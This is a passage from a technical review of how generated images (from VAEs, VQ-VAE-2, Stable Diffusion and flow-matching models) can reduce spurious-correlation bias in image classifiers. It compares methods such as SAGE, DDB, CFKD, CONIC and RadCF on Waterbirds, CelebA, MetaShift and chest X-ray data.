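| 1 | 50.3% | 51.1% | 52.7% |

Raising the bias level from 0.5 to 0.95 lowered the classifier's score by 9.6 points. The best set of generated images recovered 2.5 of those points, or about a quarter.

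At a bias level of 1, the classifier still performed close to chance with generated images. Every man in the training set was healthy and every woman had effusion, like the red 0s and green 1s. If the generator produces a man with healthy lungs instead of a man with effusion, the classifier receives healthy male X-rays with both labels. If it produces a woman instead, sex still predicts the label. Either mistake would keep the AUC near 50%, so we can't tell from the score which one occurred.

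The paper reports that generated images improved performance at every bias level and every share of labels. The best of the six methods did so in every setting, but 7 of the 126 results were lower than the result without generated images. Five of these were with all labels available, two at a bias level of 0.5 and three at 0.9. Four of the seven came from deterministic counterfactual images. The largest drop was 1.6 points. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the table doesn't give the spread between runs, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

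### Few labels are not the same as few images

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels for only 20%, 10%, 5% and 1% of the data. With 1% of the labels and a bias level of 0.5, adding images sampled with causal conditioning raised the AUC from 78.3% to 87.2%. This 8.9-point gain is the largest in the study, although at that bias level there was no artificial link between sex and disease to remove. Much of the benefit when labels are scarce must therefore come from something other than debiasing.

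The likely source is the unlabelled images, which the generator still used. It comes from Ibrahim, Warr and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Causal Generative Models*, and consists of a VAE with an extra output that predicts missing labels. For an unlabelled image with one unknown label, the loss is

Σ_y q(y | x) · loss(x, y) + KL(q(y | x) ‖ p(y)).

Here q(y | x) is the predicted probability of each label, loss(x, y) is the usual VAE loss if that label were correct, and p(y) is the model's prior for the label. So an X-ray without a label still trains the model to generate lungs. Training starts with only labelled images so that the predictions are fairly accurate before the model relies on them. Images with uncertain predictions count for less.

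The 2024 paper also shows what happens when the images themselves are scarce. Its comparison model, an earlier generator, could train only on labelled images. Both models had to change the disease status of chest X-rays from the MIMIC collection, and a separate classifier then judged whether the new status was visible. In this table, an AUC of 0.5 means that the requested change could not be seen:

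| Labelled share of 50,000 images | Trained on labelled images only | Trained on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Trained on about 5,000 labelled images, the earlier generator barely learned to draw the disease. The newer one did much better with the same number of labelled images and 45,000 unlabelled ones. Some of the difference may come from the models' designs, but Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern on coloured digits, where labels for 1,000 of 60,000 images were enough for the generator to change digits almost perfectly.

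Predicted labels could shrink the rare group further in a biased dataset. If the few labelled men are nearly all healthy, the predictor will tend to classify an unlabelled man with effusion as healthy. The generator would then train on his X-ray as an example of a healthy man, and the rare group would lose one of its few images. The later experiment's results are consistent with this. With 1% of the labels, the best gain from generated images shrank from 8.9 points at a bias level of 0.5 to 6.2 at 0.8, 4.6 at 0.9 and 3.4 at 0.95. Other effects of the bias on the generator could produce the same decline.

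### Sampled or counterfactual images

The share of labels also affected which type of generated image worked better. These are the AUCs with causal conditioning, averaged over the four bias levels from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Labels available | No generated images | Sampled images | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| 20% | 81.7% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 80.4% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
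| 5% | 78.0% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| 1% | 75.4% | 81.0% | 79.1% |

Counterfactual images had a small advantage when all the labels were available, and sampled images had a larger one when 5% or fewer were. Ibrahim and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. A counterfactual image keeps real detail from the X-ray it starts from, but that X-ray must be labelled, so when labels are scarce, the generated images are all variations on a few patients. Sampled images come from random draws of the latent variables, so the number of labelled X-rays doesn't limit how many the model can generate.

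Fidelity was measured by comparing the features that a network trained on chest X-rays extracted from real and generated images. With 1% of the labels and causal conditioning, the FID (lower is better) was 1.73 for counterfactual images and 3.31 for sampled ones. Counterfactual images also scored better on two other distance measures, but sampled images scored better on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where a higher score usually means a closer match.

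They measured diversity by the average distance between images in feature space, the overall spread, the share of images without a very close neighbour, and how evenly the images filled a set of clusters. Sampled images were more diverse than the counterfactual ones, especially when labels were scarce. At 1% of the labels, the counterfactual images were mostly closer to real X-rays but trained a worse classifier, which supports the view that diversity mattered more there.

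Counterfactual images can be made from photographs in the common groups, so the small size of the rare groups need not limit how diverse the images are. With 1,057 photographs of waterbirds on water, each of the 1,001 additional images of waterbirds on land could show a different bird. The generator would still have to learn from 56 photographs how a waterbird looks on land, including its shadow and the grass in front of its feet. If it sampled the whole image instead of editing a photograph, it would also have to generate the bird.

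### Side effects of changing one variable

Changing one property of an image often changes others. In tests on CheXpert, Ibrahim and colleagues altered whether an X-ray showed effusion and estimated the patient's age before and after. The estimate shifted by 9.7 years with undirected conditioning, 3.8 with causal conditioning and 3.5 with deterministic conditioning. When they altered lung volume, the apparent disease status should have stayed the same, but it flipped in about 30% of images even with causal and deterministic conditioning. If an engineer treated lung volume as the spurious feature and kept the original disease labels, many of the new images would be mislabelled.

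Undirected conditioning can create a second bias because it makes healthy patients younger and patients with effusion older. A generated set that breaks the link between sex and disease then strengthens the link between age and disease. Ibrahim and colleagues saw this effect when they trained classifiers on CheXpert with 10% of the labels and tested them on MIMIC. Without generated images, the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 8.7 points. Adding generated images reduced it to 7.0 points with undirected conditioning, 5.5 with deterministic conditioning and 5.2 with causal conditioning.

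Overall AUC on the MIMIC images rose from 87.3% to between 89.0% and 89.7%, so the benefit carried over to another hospital. The gap between the sexes was small from the start and hardly changed, going from 2.1 points to between 1.9 and 2.0, even though sex was the variable that had been balanced.

### A strong correlation with a few exceptions

At a bias level of 0.95, the exceptions show what the rare combinations look like, but a generator may still fail to separate the two properties. Reddy, Dash and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, study this problem. A confounder is a common cause that makes two properties go together, such as a country in which cows of one colour also graze on one kind of land. For images whose properties are linked only through confounders, Reddy and colleagues prove that their measure of confounding between properties A and B is

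2 · I(A; B),

or twice the mutual information. An engineer can estimate it by counting how often each pair occurs. For ten digits and ten colours, they obtained 0.07 at a correlation of 0.1, 1.24 at 0.5 and 4.04 at 0.95. In these units the maximum is 2 ln 10, or about 4.61, when each digit always has its own colour.

Their method, CONIC, learns a change where both versions exist and applies it elsewhere. Suppose most 7s are red and most red digits are 7s:

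1. Collect the red 7s and the few red digits that are not 7s.
2. Train a network to turn the other red digits into red 7s, such as a red 9 into a red 7.
3. Apply this network to digits that are neither red nor 7s. A green 9 should become a green 7.
4. Repeat for other pairs of properties, and add the new images to the training set.

The network is a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs. A second network translates each result back, and the loss penalises any difference from the original image. CONIC adds two fixed networks that penalise the translation if the digit stays the same or the colour changes. The method assumes that turning a 9 into a 7 works the same way for every colour. It also needs some red digits that aren't 7s, so it can't be used when colour and digit always match.

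Reddy and colleagues tested it on digits whose colours or textures matched the label in about 95% of training images. The strokes were also thin for every digit from 0 to 4 and thick for every digit from 5 to 9. In the test images, all these properties varied independently. For CelebA, the table gives accuracy on blond men:

| Images added to the training set | Coloured digits | Digits with coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | CelebA |
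|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
| from a conditional GAN | 41.9% | 30.7% | 17.5% | 71.0% |
| from a conditional VAE | 49.6% | 42.0% | 34.2% | 71.5% |
| from the CGN | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 69.3% |
| from CONIC | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

Images from the conditional GAN made the classifier worse on all three sets of digits. Published samples show that the GAN did not separate the properties of the digits, even though it received the attributes as inputs. A generator conditioned on label and nuisance may therefore fail to follow both, even with thousands of images that break the correlation.

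The CGN also scored far lower here than in Sauer and Geiger's tests, where it reached 89.0% on digits with coloured backgrounds. One likely reason is that the new spurious feature, stroke thickness, falls outside the CGN's built-in structure, which covers colour and texture. The CGN draws the whole outline with one network, so it can recolour a thin 0 but has no control for making it thick.

Part of CONIC's advantage comes from its extra losses. On CelebA, accuracy was 73.7% without the two added networks and 78.7% without an additional loss in the classifier's own training. Reddy and colleagues say that counterfactual generation gets harder as confounding increases, but they did not measure image quality at several levels of confounding. Their results show large failures at one high level, but not how quality declines as confounding increases.

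A classifier trained only on the 5% of digits that broke the main correlation scored 34.4%, 17.2% and 17.7% on the three sets of digits, worse than one trained normally on all the images. Discarding the common images worked on Waterbirds with a pretrained network, but here the network was not pretrained, and discarding those images removed most of the useful variety.

### Copies of the rare images

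When a group has only a few dozen images, a generator can reduce its training loss by memorising them. The VQ-VAE-2 codes for an ImageNet photograph take at least 17,000 bits under the trained priors, calculated from the losses that Razavi and colleagues report. A prior that had memorised the codes for the 56 images of waterbirds on land, and sampled them with equal probability, would need only about 5.8 bits (log₂ 56) per image. Maximum-likelihood training favours memorisation if the network is large enough and trains for long enough.

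Such a generator would produce the 1,001 missing waterbirds on land by repeating each of the 56 photographs about 18 times, which has nearly the same effect as giving each photograph a higher weight.

Razavi and colleagues checked VQ-VAE-2 for memorisation by comparing its average loss on training photographs with its average loss on unseen ones. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a model could memorise all of them with little effect on the training average. Detecting this requires comparing the losses within each group.

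The loss on unseen images may be slow to reveal that a generator is copying its training set. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes pairs of diffusion models trained on separate sets of faces from CelebA. After a certain point in training, the two models' images grew increasingly different, and each model's images became more like its own training set, although the loss on unseen images had not yet started to rise. The paper attributes this to the network learning coarse structure in much the same way from any sample of faces, but depending more on the particular images for fine detail. If the same applies to autoregressive models, a generator could draw birds with varied outlines and still copy the plumage of the 56 it was trained on.

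Several tests can supplement the loss:

- PixelCNN gives an exact probability for every image, so an engineer can check whether it favours the training images of a rare group over unseen images of the same group.
- For each generated image, the engineer can find the nearest real one in a pool with equal numbers of training and unseen images. If the training images are nearest much more than half the time, the generator is copying.
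- Two generators trained on separate halves of the data should produce similar images if both have learned the general pattern.

*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) cites other tests, including one that looks for training images in a generator's latent space. All of these tests become noisy when a group is tiny. Splitting 56 photographs in half leaves 28 to train each generator, and holding some back for testing leaves fewer for training.

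### When rare images take over

A VQ-VAE can also produce far too many images of a rare type. Lai, Zou and Lerman (2022), in *Robust Vector Quantized-Variational Autoencoder*, trained models on 10,000 ordinary faces and a smaller number of faces with masks. The VQ-VAE had a PixelCNN prior, and none of the models received a label for the mask. They then drew 10,000 images from each model, and a classifier trained on equal numbers of both types counted the masks:

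| Masked faces in training | Masked faces from the VQ-VAE | Masked faces from a GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 4% |
| 10% | 86% | 10% |
| 15% | 98% | 15% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 31% |

The GAN roughly reproduced the training proportions, while the VQ-VAE greatly exaggerated the share of rare images. Blurry faces that the classifier mistook for masked ones can't explain much of the excess, because the paper's modified VQ-VAE produced images of similar quality and the classifier labelled only 2% of them as masked. The pattern was the same for bedroom pictures, where black rectangles covered parts of the room in 5% of the training set but 33% of the VQ-VAE's samples.

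Lai and colleagues don't identify the cause. Masks and black rectangles are large, plain areas, which an autoregressive prior can easily continue once it has sampled the first few codes. If that is the reason, rare images with complicated content, such as a heron in a forest, might not take over in the same way.

The result is partly encouraging for debiasing because, at 5%, the training set had only about 526 masked faces, yet the model generated thousands of images that a classifier recognised as masked. Lai and colleagues did not test whether these were new faces or copies. The result also shows that an engineer can't assume a VQ-VAE's samples will match the training proportions. Conditioning on the nuisance should keep the rare type at the right rate, but only if the prior follows the condition.

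The modified model would be unsuitable for debiasing because it assigns the 20% of training images with the largest reconstruction errors to a second codebook, then generates only from the first. On Waterbirds, this could remove the photographs that break the correlation between bird type and background.

### How many examples would be enough

None of these experiments gives a minimum number of images per group. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the share of labels and the bias level, but their generator was also trained on the unlabelled images. Lai and colleagues varied the number of rare images, but did not condition the generator on the type or train a classifier on the generated images.

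The decisive test proposed earlier varies the number of photographs in each rare group. To separate the effect of images from that of labels, the experimenter would compare three sets: 50 labelled photographs, 1,000 photographs of which 50 are labelled, and 1,000 labelled photographs. Comparing the first two would show the effect of adding unlabelled images, and comparing the last two would show the effect of labelling them. A run with no photographs of the rare group would show what the generator's structure lets it produce without examples of that group.

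Each run needs two checks on the generated images in addition to worst-group accuracy. A classifier trained on balanced real photographs would count how many generated images show the requested label and nuisance. The nearest-image test would check for copying, using a large set of unseen photographs from the rare group.

The minimum group size for that generator and type of image would be the smallest at which the images pass both checks and the classifier beats rebalancing. That minimum might still be too large to be useful. If the generator needed 1,000 photographs of waterbirds on land to generate them reliably, the engineer would already have enough real ones to rebalance the training set without it.

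## Whether generators pretrained on other data overcome a small training set

A generator trained only on Waterbirds must learn what a waterbird on land looks like from 56 photographs. If it was first pretrained on two billion captioned pictures from the web, its training data probably included ducks on lawns and gulls in car parks. It then needs the biased photographs only to learn what pictures for this task look like and which birds count as waterbirds. The upper limit on accuracy that *Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* describes does not apply to such a generator.

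The published tests use diffusion models or closely related models. An engineer could pretrain VQ-VAE-2 the same way, by fitting its codebook and priors to a large dataset and then adapting them to the biased one.

### How SAGE adapts Stable Diffusion

SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, works without anyone recording the nuisance:

1. The pretrained image encoder CLIP turns each training image into a list of numbers. Within each class, a clustering algorithm groups images with similar numbers and decides for itself how many clusters to make.
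2. Each cluster gets a token, which is an invented word whose meaning the generator has to learn. A prompt consists of "a photo of", the class name and the token.
3. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trains on the images and their prompts.
4. SAGE merges tokens of the same class that have come to mean nearly the same thing.
5. The generator makes as many new images as there are real ones, drawing on rare clusters more often. The classifier trains in the ordinary way on both sets together.
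6. The generator makes a second, small set with equally many images from every merged cluster, and the engineer refits the classifier's last layer on it.

Step 3 uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Each layer of the generator multiplies its input by a large grid of weights W. LoRA freezes W and learns a correction made from two thin grids, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. At rank 128, the setting that Luo and colleagues chose, B and A hold 256,000 between them. Freezing W preserves most of what the generator learned from the web. The loss is the usual one for diffusion models,

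E‖ε − ε̂(z_t, t, y, e_k)‖²,

where ε is the noise added to the compressed image, z_t the noisy result at step t, ε̂ the network's estimate of the noise, y the class and e_k the vector for the token of cluster k. Training adjusts the LoRA weights and the token vectors together.

In step 5, SAGE chooses a merged cluster G of N_G images with probability

(1/N_G) / Σ(1/N_G′).

With only two clusters, of 1,000 and 50 images, the method would draw from the small one 20 times as often as the large one. Of 1,050 generated images, 1,000 would belong to the small cluster and 50 to the large one, giving each cluster 1,050 in total. Waterbirds has 39 merged clusters, and the balance is only partial. Luo and colleagues estimate that landbirds on water rise from 3.8% to 21.6% of the training set and waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%. They based these estimates on the real images in each cluster and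 did not check the backgrounds of the generated ones.

The method relies on clusters that separate the nuisance values. Luo and colleagues measured this separation by purity, the share of images whose nuisance value is the most common one in their cluster. Purity was 93.7% on Waterbirds and 98.2% on CelebA. Putting each class into a single cluster would already give 86% on Waterbirds, but only 58% on CelebA, so the Waterbirds figure is less impressive than it looks.

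### Worst-group accuracy with and without group labels

Luo and colleagues also tested SAGE on MetaShift, which has 1,024 training photographs of cats and dogs. In the training photographs, cats appear with beds and sofas, and dogs with benches and bicycles. In the test photographs, both appear with shelves. The table compares SAGE's worst-group accuracy with published results for other methods. DaC (Decompose-and-Compose) combines parts of real photographs from different classes and uses no generative model. DFR refits the last layer on balanced real photographs.

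| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | none | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| SAGE | none | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| DaC | tuning | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| group DRO | training and tuning | 89.9% | 88.9% | not reported |
| DFR | refitting and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |

SAGE comes within about three points of the best method on Waterbirds and CelebA without using group labels. If the labels are available, rebalancing real photographs works slightly better on both datasets. SAGE raised average accuracy from 90.8% to 93.5% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 95.5% to 90.1% on CelebA.

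SAGE's lead on MetaShift is harder to interpret. The training set has no cats with benches, so the bias level is effectively 1. SAGE clusters each class separately and never uses a token learned from dogs to generate a cat, so it isn't designed to produce a cat with a bench. Its gain probably comes from greater variety within each class.

Stable Diffusion also helps less when its pretraining data included few relevant images. On photographs of skin lesions, in which hair and gel bubbles are spurious features, SAGE again scored highest, but its AUC of 57.8% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best earlier method reached 55.1%, and ordinary training with standard augmentation reached 38.9%.

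### Targeting, adaptation and refitting

More pictures from a pretrained generator are not enough. Luo and colleagues gave unadapted Stable Diffusion a prompt with only the class name, added the results to the real images, and compared them with SAGE's images before any refitting:

| Images added | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| untargeted | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
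| SAGE | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |

SAGE's images differ from the untargeted ones because SAGE both adapts the generator and favours rare clusters. Luo and colleagues measured the two effects separately on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 75.6% when the adapted generator sampled clusters in their original proportions, 76.1% when it sampled all clusters equally often, and 77.5% when it favoured the rare ones. Adapting the generator therefore accounts for 5.1 of the 7 points between untargeted and targeted images, and favouring rare clusters accounts for the other 1.9.

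These differences may not be reliable. Luo and colleagues used one fixed random seed for the comparison with untargeted images, while accuracy from ordinary training on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across three runs. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with the number of generated images. Adding a quarter as many generated images as real ones lowered it to 65.9%, adding half as many left it at 73.2%, and only adding an equal number raised it.

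Most of SAGE's improvement comes from its last step, which refits the network's last layer on generated images. This step alone, without adding generated images to the training set, supplies 78% of the total gain on Waterbirds, 85% on CelebA and 62% on MetaShift. Luo and colleagues tested the contribution of adding generated images to the training set by refitting the last layer on real validation images instead. A network trained on both real and generated images beat one trained on real images alone by 18.5 points on CelebA, 7.9 on MetaShift and 0.6 on Waterbirds, where the standard deviation was 1.0.

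ASPIRE, an earlier method, shows the same pattern. It uses a language model to find spurious features in captions and a text-to-image model to make pictures without them. In the CelebA results that Luo and colleagues list, ASPIRE reaches 50.5% with ordinary training and 85.5% with DFR. DFR without generated images reaches 88.3%.

### Generated or real images for the last layer

Since the refitting matters so much, the most useful comparison is between generated and real images in that step alone. Luo and colleagues trained a network on the original images and refitted its last layer on a balanced set of each kind:

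| Refitting set | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| real validation images | 89.7% (532 images) | 62.8% (728) | 69.5% (68) |
| generated, small set | 84.1% (312) | 80.2% (376) | 62.6% (44) |
| generated, medium set | 88.6% (468) | 82.6% (564) | 68.5% (88) |
| generated, large set | 85.9% (624) | 79.5% (752) | 73.4% (132) |

The generated images seem to score up to 20 points higher on CelebA, but 62.8% is far below the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues published for DFR. For both kinds of image, Luo and colleagues used one random draw of the balanced set instead of ten and left out the penalty on unhelpful features. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men, so a single balanced draw keeps only 182 of the 8,535 women without blond hair, about 2%, and may represent them badly. The last layer also has more inputs (2,048) than there are images, so without a penalty many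 different settings fit the data. On Waterbirds, where a draw keeps 28% of the largest group, the simplified procedure scored only about three points below the published figure.

The CelebA row therefore shows that generated images hold up better under a crude procedure, but not that they beat real images under a good one.

Another test used real training images instead of validation images, matching the generated set's clusters and number of images per cluster. The generated images gave better results on all three datasets (85.9% against 80.8%, 79.5% against 69.0% and 73.4% against 67.9%). Luo and colleagues attribute this to chance in choosing which real images to keep. Another likely reason is that the network had memorised some of the rare real images during training but had not seen the generated ones.

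Generating images also takes more computation than refitting a classifier's last layer on existing photographs, which requires neither adapting a generator nor making new images. On consumer graphics cards, adapting Stable Diffusion took about 16 hours of processor time for Waterbirds and 128 for CelebA, and making the additional training images took another 1 and 24 hours, respectively.

### Replacing the bird and keeping the background

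Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, keep the real background and generate a new object in front of it. Their method, which later papers call DDB (Diffusion Driven Balancing), turns a landbird in a forest into a waterbird in the same forest:

1. For each class, it learns a token that describes the object, using 20 to 40 images from the rare groups.
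2. It selects the images that an ordinary classifier finds easiest, because these usually follow the spurious correlation.
3. A segmentation model finds the object from a word such as "bird" and marks it with a mask M.
4. Stable Diffusion 2 redraws the masked area, using the other class's token.
5. Two tests discard failed edits, and the classifier trains again on the real images and the remaining edits, with extra weight on the edits.

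To redraw only the bird, the program adds noise only inside the mask:

z_t = (1 − M) ⊙ z₀ + M ⊙ (√ᾱ_t z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε).

Here z₀ is the compressed original, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls as the noise increases. Where M is 0, the code is unchanged.

The tests in step 5 use the original, biased classifier. An edit passes the first test only if the classifier's probability for the old class falls below that class's average over the training images, which removes pictures in which almost nothing changed. The second test measures how much the masked area contributes to the classifier's score for the new class, which removes pictures whose prediction changed for some other reason. Using a biased classifier is risky because it may still classify a perfectly drawn waterbird in a forest as a landbird. The first test reduces this risk by requiring only a lower probability for the old class, not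 a correct prediction.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| DDB without discarding failed edits | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| DDB | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

DDB's worst-group accuracy is within 0.1 points of DFR's on Waterbirds and 2.5 points lower on CelebA. DDB lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 96.0% to 87.3%, a larger drop than SAGE's. Unlike SAGE, DDB gets these results without refitting the last layer separately, so generated images can work during ordinary training if they replace the right part of the picture and are given enough weight.

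DDB could help most on MetaShift, where it replaces dogs with cats to create combinations that the training set lacks, such as a cat on a bench. It beats DFR by 8.4 points on this dataset, but the test backgrounds are all shelves, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on the missing combinations. DaC, which recombines real photographs, came within three points of DDB on MetaShift and within one on Waterbirds.

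The small margins depend on tuning. Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 88.9% without the learned tokens and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93% and 90.3% with tokens learned from 10, 20, 30 and 40 images, respectively. The reported standard deviation of 0.1 covers only repeated runs of the final training, so the tie with DFR at 93% may somewhat overstate DDB's performance.

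Hair was harder to replace than birds because the segmentation model often failed to find it on people who were bald or wore hats. The second step also worked poorly on CelebA, where the easiest images of people without blond hair included 6,875 from one group and 5,125 from the other.

### Counterexamples chosen by a teacher

Outside knowledge can also enter through someone who checks the images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) take this route in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses the classifier's own mistakes to find the missing images:

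1. The program takes a training image and edits it with a diffusion model until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher looks at the image before and after the edit and decides whether the feature that defines the label has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edited image goes into the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again, and the process repeats.

Suppose a classifier uses a person's sex to recognise blond hair. Given a picture of a blond woman, the program may change the classifier's answer to "not blond" by turning her into a man and leaving the hair unchanged. The teacher still labels the hair blond, so the picture becomes a new example of a blond man without anyone having to name the spurious feature beforehand.

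Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images per task and a correlation of 0.96, equivalent to a bias level of 0.98. The exception was a set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles with a natural correlation. They report accuracy averaged over the four groups, so a classifier that relies entirely on the spurious feature scores about 50%:

| Task | Ordinary | Unguided diffusion edits | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
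|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark or bright square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| smiling or not | 51.3% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| blond or not | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| cancer or healthy tissue | 55.3% | 55.3% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| stage of follicle | 65.9% | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

The unguided edits came from the same diffusion model and helped on only two tasks. CFKD's advantage must therefore come largely from choosing which edits to make and how to label them. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance. CFKD also worked when the correlation was perfect, because the teacher can recognise a combination that the training set never contained.

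In most experiments the teacher was a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. An engineer with such data could use that classifier directly, or use the data to rebalance the training set, so these results show what CFKD can do when the teacher's feedback is excellent. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but Bender and colleagues report that test only for the squares, at a correlation of 0.6.

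Pretraining the classifier reduced CFKD's advantage over DFR. On the tissue images, CFKD led by 6.8 points when the classifier started from random weights, but by 1.6 points when Bender and colleagues fitted only a last layer on top of UNI, a large network already trained on tissue images. A classifier with good features needs fewer new images to correct its decisions, which also helps explain why DFR is so hard to beat on Waterbirds.

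### Adapting a chest X-ray generator

Medical images are a stricter test of pretraining because a hospital may have few images of its own, and another hospital's scanners produce different ones. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called RadCF on the CheXpert collection and adapted it to X-rays from a second collection, NIH-14.

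RadCF uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. It compresses an image to a code z₀, mixes the code with random noise z₁ to get z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁, and trains a network to predict the direction z₁ − z₀. To edit an X-ray, RadCF gives the network the patient's actual attributes and follows the predicted directions from the code to noise, then gives it the new attributes and follows the directions back to a code. The attributes are age, sex, effusion and view (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front).

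Adapting the flow network requires training 24 million LoRA weights, compared with 766 million when training it from scratch. Xing and colleagues also retrained the encoder and decoder. When they left these unchanged, the program visibly altered the area around the lungs even in an X-ray it was supposed to reproduce without edits. Reusing a VQ-VAE-2 codebook from another dataset could cause the same problem.

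The next table shows how often a separate classifier found the requested change in the edited image:

| Share of NIH-14 used | View, adapted | View, from scratch | Sex, adapted | Sex, from scratch | Effusion, adapted | Effusion, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.2% | 84.8% | 67.6% | 62.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% |
| 5% | 99.3% | 68.4% | 91.3% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 52.3% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 96.4% | 80.5% | 86.8% | 42.9% | 73.5% |
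| 100% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 86.7% | 95.2% | 56.1% | 63.3% |

Pretraining helped clearly at 1% and 5% of the data. At 10%, the adapted model still changed the view more reliably, but the model trained from scratch was better at changing sex, age and effusion. The adapted model's edits preserved more of the original patient and looked more realistic. NIH-14 has more than 100,000 X-rays, so 10% of it is thousands of images, far more than most rare groups contain.

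Effusion was the hardest attribute to change and to measure. RadCF's measured success rate ranged from 32% to 47%, depending on which of six classifiers evaluated the same edited X-rays. Editing the view is more promising for debiasing, because the disease label can stay the same. But after RadCF changed the view, the evaluation classifier's effusion prediction matched the original status in only 72.6% of images, compared with 82.7% after a change of age. Some of these mismatches are classifier errors, and some probably occurred because the edit added or removed the disease.

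### Auditing the classifier with a second generator

Xing and colleagues then used the edited X-rays to detect and reduce a shortcut. They selected NIH-14 images so that effusion was associated with the back-to-front view at ten bias levels, from 0.50 to 0.95. At the highest level, only 31 of about 5,900 training images showed effusion from front to back. For each level, they trained a classifier, changed the view in the test images, and counted how often the diagnosis changed. It changed in 11% of images at a bias level of 0.50 and in 47% at 0.95. With ordinary distortions such as flips and colour changes, the rate showed no such trend. An engineer can use this method to check for a suspected shortcut without an unbiased test set.

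In a second experiment, they compared ways of removing it. One classifier trained on the biased images, another on a set with repeated copies of the rare combinations, a third on randomly cropped and distorted images, and a fourth on real images together with versions in which the view had changed. All the enlarged sets had the same size. At a bias level of 0.95 the results were:

| Training images | AUC, real images | AUC, view-changed images | Diagnoses that changed with the view | AUC gap between views, real images |
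|---|---|---|---|---|
| biased | 70.3% | 53.1% | 59.3% | 8.4 points |
| with rare combinations repeated | 73.4% | 58.1% | 46.8% | 3.0 points |
| with ordinary distortions | 71.4% | 52.8% | 65.5% | 3.6 points |
| with view-changed images | 71.2% | 68.3% | 11.5% | 7.1 points |

A classifier can appear robust if it has merely learned patterns specific to the generator used to test it. Xing and colleagues therefore used different versions of RadCF to generate the training and audit images. They adapted only the flow network in the version for training images, but also adapted the encoder and decoder in the version for audit images.

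This makes the audit more convincing, but the two generators are not fully independent because both started from the same model trained on CheXpert. The other three classifiers were not trained on generated images, so some of their changed diagnoses may be caused by artefacts. Passing each X-ray through the audit generator without changing the view would show how many.

Training with generated images gave a large advantage only when the test images were also generated. On real images, repeating the rare X-rays gave a slightly higher AUC and a smaller gap between views, though the differences are within the variation between runs. The real images may also be a poor test, because Xing and colleagues describe building biased test sets as well as biased training sets, and a classifier that uses the view can do well on biased test sets. There is no reported AUC for real X-rays in which view and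 effusion are independent, the kind of test set that Ibrahim and colleagues used for sex and effusion.

### Retrieved photographs as the rival

When a pretrained generator beats rebalancing, part of the gain comes from the generator's outside data, since rebalancing uses only the biased set. A fairer baseline would train the classifier with real photographs of waterbirds on land, retrieved from the generator's pretraining data.

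Geng, Hsieh and colleagues made this comparison for ordinary image recognition in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024). They could use Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its training data, the LAION-2B collection of two billion captioned images, was public. They built one training set by prompting the generator with captions for each class. They built another by searching LAION-2B, either for captions containing the class name or for images and captions that CLIP rated as similar to it. They kept the 30% of images in each class that best matched its name, removed retrieved images that duplicated test images, and fine-tuned a CLIP model on each set.

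Retrieved photographs matched or beat generated images on all five tasks. The difference was largest in telling aircraft models apart, where accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. Matching 15,000 retrieved images took 500,000 generated ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set made the classifier worse.

Artefacts explain only part of the gap. In the test described earlier, Geng and colleagues added Stable Diffusion's artefacts to the retrieved photographs, and training on the altered photographs still worked better than training on fully generated images. The generated images also had wrong content, such as an Airbus A320 with the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. Giving a waterbird the wrong bill or feet would be an equally serious error.

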